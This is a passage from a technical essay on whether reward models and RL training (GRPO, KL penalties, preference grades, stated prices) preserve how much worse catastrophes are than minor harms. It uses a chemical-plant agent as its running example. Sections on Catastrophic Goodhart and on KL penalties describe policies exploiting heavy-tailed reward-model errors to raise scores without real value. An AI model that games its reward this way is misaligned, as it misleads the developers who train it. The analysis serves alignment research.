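Existing scales of harm are too coarse to serve as the reference. *SciHazard* (2026) grades dangerous scientific questions from 1 to 5 and multiplies the grade by a measure of how usable and how new the answer is. A level-5 answer can count only five times as much as an equally usable and new level-1 answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a reasoning model to sort replies into four levels that combine severity with likelihood. The lowest level includes any extremely unlikely harm, however severe, and the highest includes both moderate and severe harms if they are likely. A researcher could still use questions from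 such benchmarks, but would need outside estimates of deaths or losses to set the target ratios.

The reports would also need controls for wording. In one version, the agent could summarise a novel in which a million people die. In another, it could prevent a release. A third version could contain only the valve command, with the facts that make it lethal placed much earlier in the log. If a reward model penalises the novel summary but not the valve command, it is responding to vocabulary.

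*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a way to examine the whole lower tail of a reward model's scores at once. The researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, then scored every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. Asking instead about the worst thing that could happen would show whether words for extinction score far below words for a nuisance or only just below them.

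Finally, the researcher should repeat the measurement on several reward models trained on the same picks from different random starting weights. If the models rank ordinary replies equally well but their ratios differ by a factor of ten or more, the ratio comes from the random starting weights rather than the raters' picks.

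## What policy training does with the score

Even if a reward model's score gaps for a lost day and for a million deaths were in the right proportion, the policy trained on it might be no more careful. If a system only keeps the best of several replies, a catastrophic reply loses to a better one whether it scores −10 or −1,000,000. Policy training uses the size of the gap as well as the order, but how much the size matters depends on what the score describes and how the training code rescales it.

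### Suppressing a bad reply

The best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ multiplies the odds of a worse reply by exp(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in score between the two replies. At τ = 1, a gap of 10 cuts the odds by a factor of about 22,000. If the starting model tells one plant operator in 1,000 to restart at once after an unexplained shutdown, the best policy does so about once in 22 million conversations. A gap of 20.7 would reduce this to once in a trillion. The gap needed grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a developer wants to cut the odds, so a reward model that identifies a reply as catastrophic doesn't need an enormous gap to suppress it.

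The gap can still be too small to make harmful outputs rare. After Puri and Prakash's politeness training, the average gap between sound and harmful medical advice was only 2.00. With τ at 1, that gap cuts the odds of the harmful advice by a factor of 7. Lowering τ to 0.1, which weakens the KL penalty, would compensate, because the same gap would then cut the odds by a factor of 485 million. But a weaker penalty also makes it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's other errors.

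*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which reward errors do damage during training. It analyses a simplified policy that answers a single prompt, with true and learned rewards between −1 and 1. A reply's advantage is its score minus the policy's current average score. Training raises or lowers each reply's log-odds in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so a reply that scores below the starting average generally loses probability. An error in how far below the average it scores is usually harmless. One example would be scoring lethal advice at −0.5 instead of −1 when the average is higher than −0.5.

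The size of the penalty does help when a bad reply resembles a good one. Instructions for a safe restart and for a dangerous one may share most of their features, so rewarding the safe instructions can also make the dangerous ones more likely. Penalizing the dangerous reply counteracts this, and the effect is stronger when the reply scores lower.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors matter little for replies the starting model hardly ever produces. The larger the error, the rarer those replies must be for the proof to hold. The proof also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, which limits the error to 2, so it doesn't cover an error of a million.

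Some scoring errors even help training. A mediocre reply that the policy already produces frequently can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time, and scoring it too low moves the policy on to something better. At the chemical plant, however, the mediocre option is to wait for the inspection, so underrating it would push the agent towards the early restart.

### Scoring what happened

These results concern scores for the reply itself. Developers of agents may instead score the outcome after the agent acts. At the plant, the KL penalty then applies only to the agent's choice to restart or wait, not to whether gas escapes, so training depends on the average score of restarting across its possible outcomes.

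The table compares the two kinds of scoring with τ at 1. In the last column, a successful restart scores 1 more than waiting, and a restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a release.

| Gap between the safe option and the catastrophe | Odds of a reply scored as catastrophic | Odds of the risky restart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | fall 22,000-fold | rise 2.7-fold |
| 1,000 | fall 10^434-fold | rise 2.5-fold |
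| 10,000 | fall 10^4,343-fold | stay about the same |
| 1,000,000 | fall 10^434,294-fold | fall 10^43-fold |

A reward gap of 10 is enough to suppress the catastrophic reply. The same gap makes the risky restart more common, because it is too small for one disaster to outweigh 9,999 small gains. To discourage the restart, the reward model has to represent how much worse the disaster is, which is hard to learn from pairwise comparisons.

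Another limit of training on outcomes is that a disaster's score has no effect unless the disaster happens during training. In 1,000 practice restarts, there is a 90% chance that no release happens. A simulator could make releases more frequent, but the developer would have to correct for the extra frequency to avoid making the agent too cautious.

A rater can instead weigh the probability and the harm. If an engineer reads the shutdown log and rejects an early restart because gas might escape, that choice already accounts for both. The reward model then only has to score restarting somewhat below waiting, and never has to score the release itself. A gap of 5 would cut the odds of restarting by a factor of 148. Marklund and Van Roy's raters work this way, judging the beginning of a run by the futures it could lead to.

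This depends on what the rater can see. A rater who sees only that a restart succeeded and saved a day will prefer it to waiting. The engineer also has to get the risk roughly right, and the reward model has to learn which facts in the log made the restart dangerous. If it learns only that engineers dislike restarts, it will penalise safe ones too. A developer who combines such a score with a separate penalty for actual releases would count the same risk twice.

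### How group-relative training removes the size

Even when an outcome's score is correct, policy training can discard the score's magnitude before it affects the policy. Clipping scores at a floor does this, and normalisation can do it without an explicit floor.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used training method that normalises scores in this way. The paper on DeepSeekMath, a mathematical language model, introduced it, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using GRPO in a large training run that consisted mostly of coding tasks. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the standard version computes

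advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones.

Suppose one response is a catastrophe and scores D points less than the other G − 1 responses, which all have the same score s. The group mean is s − D/G. The catastrophe lies D(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others lies D/G above it. The population variance, which is the average of the squared distances, is

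[D²(G − 1)²/G² + (G − 1)D²/G²] / G = D²(G − 1)/G².

The standard deviation is therefore D√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the catastrophe's distance from the mean by this gives

advantage of the catastrophe = −√(G − 1).

D cancels out, so in a group of eight, the catastrophe gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it scored −10 or −1,000,000, and each other response gets +0.38. If seven responses were perfect and the eighth had one spelling mistake, the eighth would also get −2.65.

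Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared distances by G − 1 instead of G. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is then 2.47. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates this value for a response that scores slightly higher than seven equally good ones, and a single complete success among seven failures gets the same advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. The advantages then record which response scored higher but not by how much, as a pairwise preference does.

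The other responses in a group usually have different scores. As one score becomes more extreme, its advantage still approaches the same limit, and the differences among the other advantages shrink to zero, as Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. The next table shows this for a group with four successful restarts that score 3, three waits that score 2 and one release.

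| Score of the release | Advantage of the release | Advantage of a successful restart | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.630 | 0.478 | 0.239 |
| −100 | −2.646 | 0.391 | 0.361 |
| −1,000,000 | −2.646 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

Making the release 100,000 times worse hardly changes its advantage, but it removes almost all of the difference in advantage between a successful restart and waiting. The policy therefore learns less from the ordinary runs in that group.

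For a reply that is catastrophic in itself, −2.65 may be enough, because training makes the reply less likely every time the policy produces it. But for an action that only sometimes ends in catastrophe, the normalisation badly distorts the trade-off. Suppose the plant agent usually waits, and a group contains one early restart and seven waits. The restart gets +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it causes a release. On average, groups like this one make restarting more common if more than half of restarts succeed, even if a release scores −1,000,000. If the agent already restarts half the time, and a release scores just as badly, training makes restarting more common on average when the risk of a release is below about 26%.

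Without the division, the two advantages in the group with one restart would be +0.875 and about −875,000. They would balance at a risk of 1 in 1,000,003, the correct break-even probability for these scores.

Raising the penalty doesn't avoid the problem. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a developer subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward and then normalises the result. The standard deviation used to normalise depends on the penalty too, so changing the penalty's weight also changes the influence of the rest of the reward. Suppose one run in eight incurs the penalty, the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. By the paper's formula, raising the penalty from 10 to 100 increases its effective weight by about 4% and cuts the effective weight of the rest of the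 reward almost tenfold.

Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and the penalty separately before combining them, which lets the developer control the balance between the two. But their penalty depends only on whether a run broke a rule, so a minor violation and a lethal one count equally.

### Training without the division

Several developers have left out the division for reasons unrelated to catastrophes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean, and identifies the division as the step that changes the training objective. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model trained without the division because it inflates the advantages on questions so easy or so hard that nearly all answers score the same. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also reports subtracting only the mean when training a model for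 science and mathematics problems.

Both of these models were also trained without a KL penalty. Olmo 3 reports that removing it did not destabilise training, while Aryabhata 2 reports that there was not enough memory to keep the copy of the starting model that the penalty requires. Without a KL penalty, the calculation with exp(−gap/τ) no longer gives the final odds. How far a bad reply's probability falls then depends on how often training samples it and when training stops.

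*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives similar advantages to a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, even though the differences in quality are much larger in the first group. In a diagnostic run, removing the division made the reward rise faster and reach a higher peak. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. When scores are noisy and close together, the division can turn noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

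Division by the group's standard deviation remains common. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists it as a default, along with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. It says the group-relative calculation is meant to match the "comparative nature of reward models".

The documentation also warns that without the division, the size of each update depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. A developer who wants catastrophes to count in proportion to how bad they are needs this, but it makes training hard to control. One score of −1,000,000 would produce an update roughly a million times the usual size. Many training programs prevent such jumps by capping the length of the gradient, the combined change to all the policy's parameters. The advantage would still reflect the size of the score, but the change to the policy might not.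 The capped update would point almost entirely away from the catastrophe, and the rest of the batch would have almost no influence.

A compromise in Hugging Face's library subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With 64 groups of eight, a single catastrophe among otherwise equal scores would get an advantage of about −20 instead of −2.65, but that advantage would be the same however low the catastrophe scored. The limit on an advantage's size depends on how many scores the code pools. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) calculates that the limit rises from 1.5 with four samples to about 14 with 200, the size of the pool when the code treats every step of an agent's run as a separate sample. The limit would reach a million only with about a trillion samples.

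Leaving out the division preserves a large penalty only if the reward contains one, and the rewards for the policies trained without it had little magnitude to preserve. Aryabhata 2's reward, for example, is the product of an accuracy score and a format score.

### Steeper penalties for low scores

A developer who thinks the reward model understates serious harm can stretch the low end of its scale before training the policy. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) applies the economic idea of diminishing marginal utility, by which a starving person values the first loaf of bread far more than the hundredth. The method sets a threshold for an acceptable score, gives less and less weight to further gains above it, and multiplies any shortfall below it by a penalty factor.

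Their best settings put the threshold at 0 and the penalty factor at 2, so a score r above zero becomes log(r + 1) and a score below zero becomes 2r. They transformed only the harmlessness score, then added the helpfulness score unchanged. Suppose one reply scores 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 and 0. Both replies total 1 before the transformation. Afterward, the harmful reply's total falls to −3 and the other's stays at 1.

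They tested the method on Gemma 2B, a small language model, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the new policy to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. The extra caution therefore did not make the policy noticeably less helpful. When they set the penalty factor back to 1 and kept the logarithm, helpfulness dropped severely because the policy often avoided answering.

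Applied to the plant agent's scores of 3, 2 and −10, the same transformation gives 1.39, 1.10 and −20. The break-even probability falls from 7.7% to 1.3%. The logarithm lowers it more than the steeper penalty does, because it shrinks the benefit of a successful restart from 1 to 0.29. The agent becomes about six times as careful, which would be an improvement if the original scores were too mild by about that much.

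If a gas release and a rude reply both score −10, the transformation changes both to −20, so it doesn't show which is worse. A developer could choose a penalty factor of 100,000, but would have to base that number on something other than the comparisons, and it would apply equally to every reply below the threshold.

### The case for bounded scores

Very large scores also carry a risk. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of a reply's true value and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They find that whether a KL penalty protects the policy from the errors depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises.

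Suppose that for any large number x, one reply in x² from the starting model scores above x, so one in a trillion scores above 1,000,000. A policy could produce such replies once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave exactly like the starting model. Its average score would rise by at least 100, but its KL divergence, which the penalty is meant to keep small, would be less than 0.002. If the extreme scores are errors, users gain nothing from those replies, and the other 9,999 are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

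The outlook is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. They also say training would not necessarily find the bad policies, which are only one family among those with high scores.

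Researchers tested two reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores, but the best one scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, despite a large KL divergence of 13.35.

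These tests covered the upper tail of the scores, where a policy might find undeserved rewards, but catastrophes belong in the lower tail. Scores for the Llama model's texts had a longer tail on the low side, though the study did not examine whether those low scores reflected serious harm. A light upper tail is therefore not evidence of how well a reward model represents catastrophes.

Kwa and colleagues suggest preventing the failure with a bounded or light-tailed reward. The bound has to apply to each reply's score. If a developer bounds only the average, the policy can reach the maximum with a few extreme replies and leave the rest unchanged. A ceiling alone would stop the failure, because it comes from scores that are too high. A developer could cap scores at 10 and still allow −1,000,000. Very low scores given by mistake cause a different problem, since they make the policy avoid harmless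 replies and useful work.

A floor would protect against that, but it limits how the scores can represent a catastrophe. With rewards between −1 and 1, a break-even probability of one in a million is possible only if a successful restart scores no more than 0.000002 above waiting. With a KL penalty at τ = 1, a difference that small would have almost no effect on the policy. In every group without a release, GRPO's division would enlarge it to the same size as any other difference.

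## Asking people how much worse one outcome is

A developer can ask raters how much better one reply is than another, as well as which is better. Researchers have collected this information in several ways, including timing raters' answers and asking them for a price.

### Strength without an extra question

Raters already leave some evidence of how strongly they prefer an option. They often answer faster when the preference is strong, and several raters who see the same pair are more likely to agree. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses the order of these signals rather than their exact values. Some people read faster than others, so the method first groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as one rater's answers about texts of similar length. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest preference to weakest, and puts an anchor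 with a preference strength fixed at zero at the bottom.

Training fits the score gaps to this ranking. The probability that a comparison comes first is exp(its gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over the whole group, including the anchor. The method then removes that comparison and repeats the calculation for the next place. Suppose a rater decides three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model gives them gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The probability of the observed ranking is 0.505 × 0.506 × 0.622, or about 0.16, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For a group with only one comparison, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

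With simulated raters who made random mistakes, the correlation between fitted and true gap sizes rose from 0.53 under Bradley–Terry to 0.68. Kaufmann and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with four human labels for each pair. Ranking pairs by how much the four raters agreed improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Using response times worked poorly, perhaps because the raters also had to justify their answers. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

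Signals such as response speed and rater agreement only rank preferences by strength. They don't give ratios, and the ranking is unreliable at the extreme. People may reject a gas release and an obvious spelling error equally fast, and all four raters would agree on both.

### Grades

Besides asking people which response is better, developers most often ask them to grade how much better it is. The public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have added grades to the Bradley–Terry loss.

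- Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the gap, so the loss became −log σ(gap − m). One set of margins they tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest.
- HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1.
- A third method treats each grade as a win rate, for example 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%.

None of these methods can represent a large ratio. Suppose 1,000 raters all say that waiting is significantly better than a gas release. Without grades, their picks rule out gaps far below 6.9. A margin of 3 raises that boundary to 9.9, which lowers the break-even probability from 12.7% to 9.2% if a successful restart scores 1 above waiting. Multiplying the loss by 3 raises the boundary only to 8.0, the same as using three times as many raters. The third method gives a finite gap, but 95% corresponds to a gap of 2.9 and 65% to a gap of 0.6, so the gap for the strongest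 grade is less than five times the gap for the weakest.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. They use ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model learns the scores together with a set of thresholds that divide the possible gaps into grades. If the thresholds were 0.5, 2 and 4, a gap between 0.5 and 2 would most naturally correspond to "slightly better", and a gap above 4 to "significantly better". The probability of a middle grade is

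σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap),

and the loss is its negative logarithm.

This solves part of the problem with unanimous picks. If every rater prefers the reply without a spelling error and grades the improvement as slight, the best-fitting gap is 1.25, halfway between the thresholds, instead of infinite. But the highest grade has no upper threshold, so its probability is σ(gap − 4), which is Bradley–Terry with a margin of 4. A reply that breaks a pump and one that kills a thousand people can both receive this grade.

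On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, the new method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best alternative, a margin-trained model with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16.1% and 48.7%. On RewardBench, the new method made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, and the average score gap in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of that drop may come from the method producing smaller scores overall. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when a model fits all the training grades, multiplying every score and threshold by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so they add a penalty that keeps the thresholds small.

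In another test, they shifted training labels by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. They interpret this as robustness, because the thresholds adjust to raters who grade too generously or too harshly. But it also means that a good RewardBench score doesn't show that the grades have the right sizes.

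Grades might also help to put different prompts on a common scale. Picks alone reveal only the gap between two scores relative to the noise, which may differ between prompts. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give each prompt its own noise scale q and model the odds of a pick with (gap − margin)/q. They prove under what conditions known margins determine q. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1, and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, the margins fit a single set of scores and q remains unknown. If A beats C by 3, adding the model values for the first two pairs and subtracting the value for the third cancels the unknown gaps and leaves 1/q.

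Khorasani and colleagues estimate q from features of the prompt, because most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses, and one pair can never determine q. They keep the estimate between 0.5 and 2. With a reward model as judge, their best policy won 68% of comparisons against a DPO policy on one set of prompts and 65% on another. The limits on q let it vary between prompts by at most a factor of four. That allows modest corrections for unclear questions, but the stakes of a prompt about a chemical plant and one about a kettle could differ by far more.

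### A slider

A slider lets raters give intermediate answers. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of videos in which a robot brings a drink to a customer. People moved a slider towards the video they preferred, from 0 for no preference to 1 or −1 for a strong preference.

Wilde and colleagues assume that a rater sets the slider to the reward gap divided by αδ, where δ is the largest gap between any two available options and α is the share of δ at which the rater moves the slider all the way. An answer of 0.5 therefore means that the gap is half of αδ, but an answer of 1 means only that the gap is at least αδ. They start with many possible reward functions and use each answer to update the probability of every one, rather than minimising a loss. The update allows for normally distributed errors and for rounding.

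After 20 questions in simulated driving tasks, the slider improved the match between learned and true reward weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In two studies with 32 people in total, slider answers predicted people's later answers better than choices did. But people found choices slightly easier, and didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher after slider training.

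The slider moved in steps of 0.1, so the largest ratio between two non-zero answers was 10. If a rater puts the benefit of an early restart at 0.1 and the harm of a release at 1, the break-even probability of a release is 1/11, or about 9%. Finer steps would help less than they seem to, because Wilde and colleagues had to assume errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is 350 steps if each step is 0.001.

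Adding a catastrophe to the available options also changes the meaning of every other answer. If the end of the slider stands for a million lost days, a rater comparing a restart with a day's wait should leave it at 0. If it stands for ten, raters have to give the same answer for anything worse.

### Comparing two preferences

Raters can also judge magnitude without using a scale. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), they judge which of two preferences is stronger. A rater who prefers waiting to a release, and tidy kettle instructions to untidy ones, would say that the first preference is stronger. Because the two comparisons can come from different prompts, the answers contain information about the trade-off between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows ordinary pairwise choices lack.

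Raters can produce a numerical scale without giving any numbers, by matching the gaps between outcomes. Suppose a successful restart has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1. The rater looks for an outcome that is as far below waiting as waiting is below a successful restart, perhaps a damaged valve. Its value must be −2. The rater then looks for an outcome as far below the damaged valve as the valve is below a successful restart, and its value must be −4. Each step doubles the distance from a successful restart, so 20 doublings reach about −1,000,000. The ladder of ordinary picks needed about 455,000 steps for a gap that large.

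The general result, which Kaufmann and colleagues cite, comes from a 1955 paper by Suppes and Winet. The method needs enough outcomes for the rater to find a match at every step. With only a few, the rater could say that the step down to a release is bigger than every other step, but this would not show whether it is ten times or a million times as big.

Small errors also compound. If every supposed doubling really multiplied the distance by 2.2, the last outcome would have a value of about −7,000,000, and the developer would understate its harm sevenfold. That is still much smaller than an error of several orders of magnitude. Chittepu and colleagues draw on MACBETH, a method from decision analysis that builds value scales from judgements about differences in attractiveness.

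Their training loss for a pair of preferences is

−log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap),

with the weaker gap treated as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. This loss can push the stronger gap up but never pushes the weaker one down. Training became unstable as the gaps grew, so Chittepu and colleagues capped the weaker gap at a chosen maximum. Once a release's gap is a few units above that cap, the loss hardly pushes it further. The question put to raters can support a very large ratio, but this way of training on the answers doesn't preserve it.

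The main experiments used existing scores from language models to decide which preference was stronger. One version compared each preference with two weaker ones, and predicted held-out choices about 8 percentage points better than the nearest baseline. Another version paired preferences at random. It did worse on this usual measure of accuracy, but its gaps correlated best with the original scores, because strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger member of a pair. A developer who cares about severity should probably prefer the second version.

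### Putting a price on the difference

The most direct method is to ask people for an amount. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Some labellers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

If w is the stated value of moving from response A to response B, the loss is

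(score of B − score of A − w)².

When a single pair has several prices, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals their average. The loss does not saturate, so if raters agree on a value of 1,000,000 and the current gap is 20, its gradient strongly moves the gap towards 1,000,000, while a Bradley–Terry loss would hardly change it. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data, maximising the resulting score always selects the developer's preferred model. The proof assumes that stated values are correct and that an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent.

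Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, provided more than 25,000 judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that choosing a response and stating a price took only about 6–10% longer than choosing alone. They were paid by the hour and never had to pay the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing evidence that people usually give fairly similar answers whether payments are real or hypothetical, though nobody can test that for an event such as a lethal gas release.

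Two examples illustrate the data, one with a high value of 6.34 and one with a low value of 0.13. In the first, someone asks about common data structures, and the worse response consists only of a spreadsheet error. In the second, both responses explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal and informative. The first value is about 49 times the second, which seems reasonable for a useless answer compared with a slightly weaker one. If the smaller value were the benefit of an early restart and the larger one the harm of a release, the break-even probability of a release would be about 2%.

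### What the experiments show

Whitfill and Slocum trained policies with two versions of DPO, one using only choices and one using prices. They then compared each policy's implied reward gaps with prices in held-out data. The average squared error was 55.92% lower for the policy trained on prices.

This figure probably overstates how much more that policy had learned about importance. Training a policy on choices doesn't ensure that its gaps are in the same units as the prices. Whitfill and Slocum scaled the prices to have the same spread as Bradley–Terry gaps, but they don't report refitting the choice-trained policy's scale before measuring its error. Suppose its gaps and the prices both average zero, have the same spread, and correlate at 0.3. Multiplying the gaps by 0.3 would then cut the squared error by 35% without adding any information. A fairer test would use the correlation between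 gaps and prices, or the error after the best rescaling.

The next experiment is better evidence. Labellers gave choices and prices for three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred when the models differed only on those prompts. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The labeller liked both models equally in 12 of these. In the other 36, training on prices favoured the preferred model 32 times and training on choices did so 4 times.

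So the prices contain useful information about trade-offs between ordinary responses. But the experiment compares labellers' prices with labellers' overall judgements, and both could be wrong about a severe harm in the same way. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have made the result somewhat too favourable.

A larger experiment used simulated preferences. The policy trained on exact reward differences achieved 50% more reward than the one trained on choices, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other after 14,000. The "true" rewards came from Skywork, an existing reward model that Whitfill and Slocum had fine-tuned on their own price dataset. This model both supplied the training labels and scored the results. The experiment shows that training can use accurate magnitudes well, but it didn't test whether people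 can supply them.

The last experiment used the real prices. The first five rows of the table give the share of pairs in which the trained policy favoured the response people preferred.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
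| Substantive improvements | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Stylistic improvements | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since prices improve the results on important pairs and worsen them on style. But both policies do about as well as guessing over all pairs, and worse than guessing on substantive ones. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, and both policies lose most of the time, so a 55% increase in wins is only 2.1 percentage points. The results depend heavily on the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the price-trained policy was right on 65.0% of pairs and the other on 50.0%. With a stronger penalty, both were right on only 34.0%. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these figures.

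### Prices for a catastrophe

None of this tests extreme outcomes. The scaled prices have one peak, and their tails fall faster than those of a logistic distribution. Even a logistic distribution would put fewer than one price in 70 million more than ten standard deviations above the average. The lack of extreme prices helps when training on ordinary replies, because squared error is very sensitive to extreme values. If one price were 1,000,000, an error of 1% on it would add 100 million to the loss, while an error of 1 on each of 25,000 other prices would add only 25,000. A network trained on such data might become less accurate on ordinary replies in order to fit that one label.

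Scaling the prices also limits how large a catastrophe's price can be. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, so that a generous labeller doesn't count for more than a frugal one. Their five labellers gave 25,000 judgements, or about 5,000 each on average. If one of them gave 4,999 ordinary prices and one enormous one, the enormous price would become about 71 after the division, whether it had been a million dollars or a trillion. The division preserves the ratios among that labeller's own prices by shrinking the ordinary ones almost to zero, but the catastrophe's price is still only about 71 when compared with other labellers' ordinary prices. GRPO's division has the same effect on a single extreme score.

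Dividing by the spread can also remove real differences between topics. An engineer who labels only chemical-plant prompts might correctly give prices 1,000 times as high as someone who labels cooking prompts, but after the division both sets of prices have the same spread. A developer could avoid this by giving all labellers some of the same prompts and using those to compare their scales, but in the training data each sample had only one labeller.

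An illustration in the paper suggests another design, in which labellers divide a fixed budget across all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum leave it for future work. A budget would force people to consider trade-offs and make it harder to call everything important, but it would also limit how much worse they could rate a catastrophe than another outcome. With $100 to spend in whole cents, the largest possible ratio is about 10,000, and a labeller who used it would have one cent left for all the other prompts. A budget of points has the same limit unless the developer allows very small fractions.

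### Whether stated values grow with the harm

A developer could remove the cap and keep the original prices, but this would help only if people gave higher prices for larger harms. Often their prices barely rise, which is called scope insensitivity. In a survey published in 1993 as *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds drown. Separate groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

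Saving 100 times as many birds therefore raised the price by 10%. If the same relationship held from one human death to a million, the price for a million deaths would be only a third higher than for one. A reward model could fit such prices perfectly and still score a disaster as only slightly worse than an accident. More labellers wouldn't help, because their average answer would be wrong.

Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation*, defends such surveys by pointing out that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. People thinking about the population's survival rather than individual birds had little reason to give very different answers. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, also defends them, reviewing many other surveys and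 finding that the values people give usually rise with the size of the benefit.

These replies weaken the claim that people ignore numbers altogether. They matter less for a reward model, because a survey passes the usual test if people would reliably pay more for a larger benefit, even if the amount rises much less than the benefit does. Calculating a break-even probability requires roughly the right ratio between how bad the outcomes are. The format of the question probably matters too. Each person in the bird survey saw only one number, much as a labeller rates one pair of responses at a time. Someone who sees one death, a hundred deaths and a million deaths side by side can at least notice when their answers are out of proportion.

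Even a side-by-side comparison depends on what people think they are comparing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Like Chittepu and colleagues, they asked which difference was larger. Most people thought the difference between the first two outcomes was greater than that between the last two.

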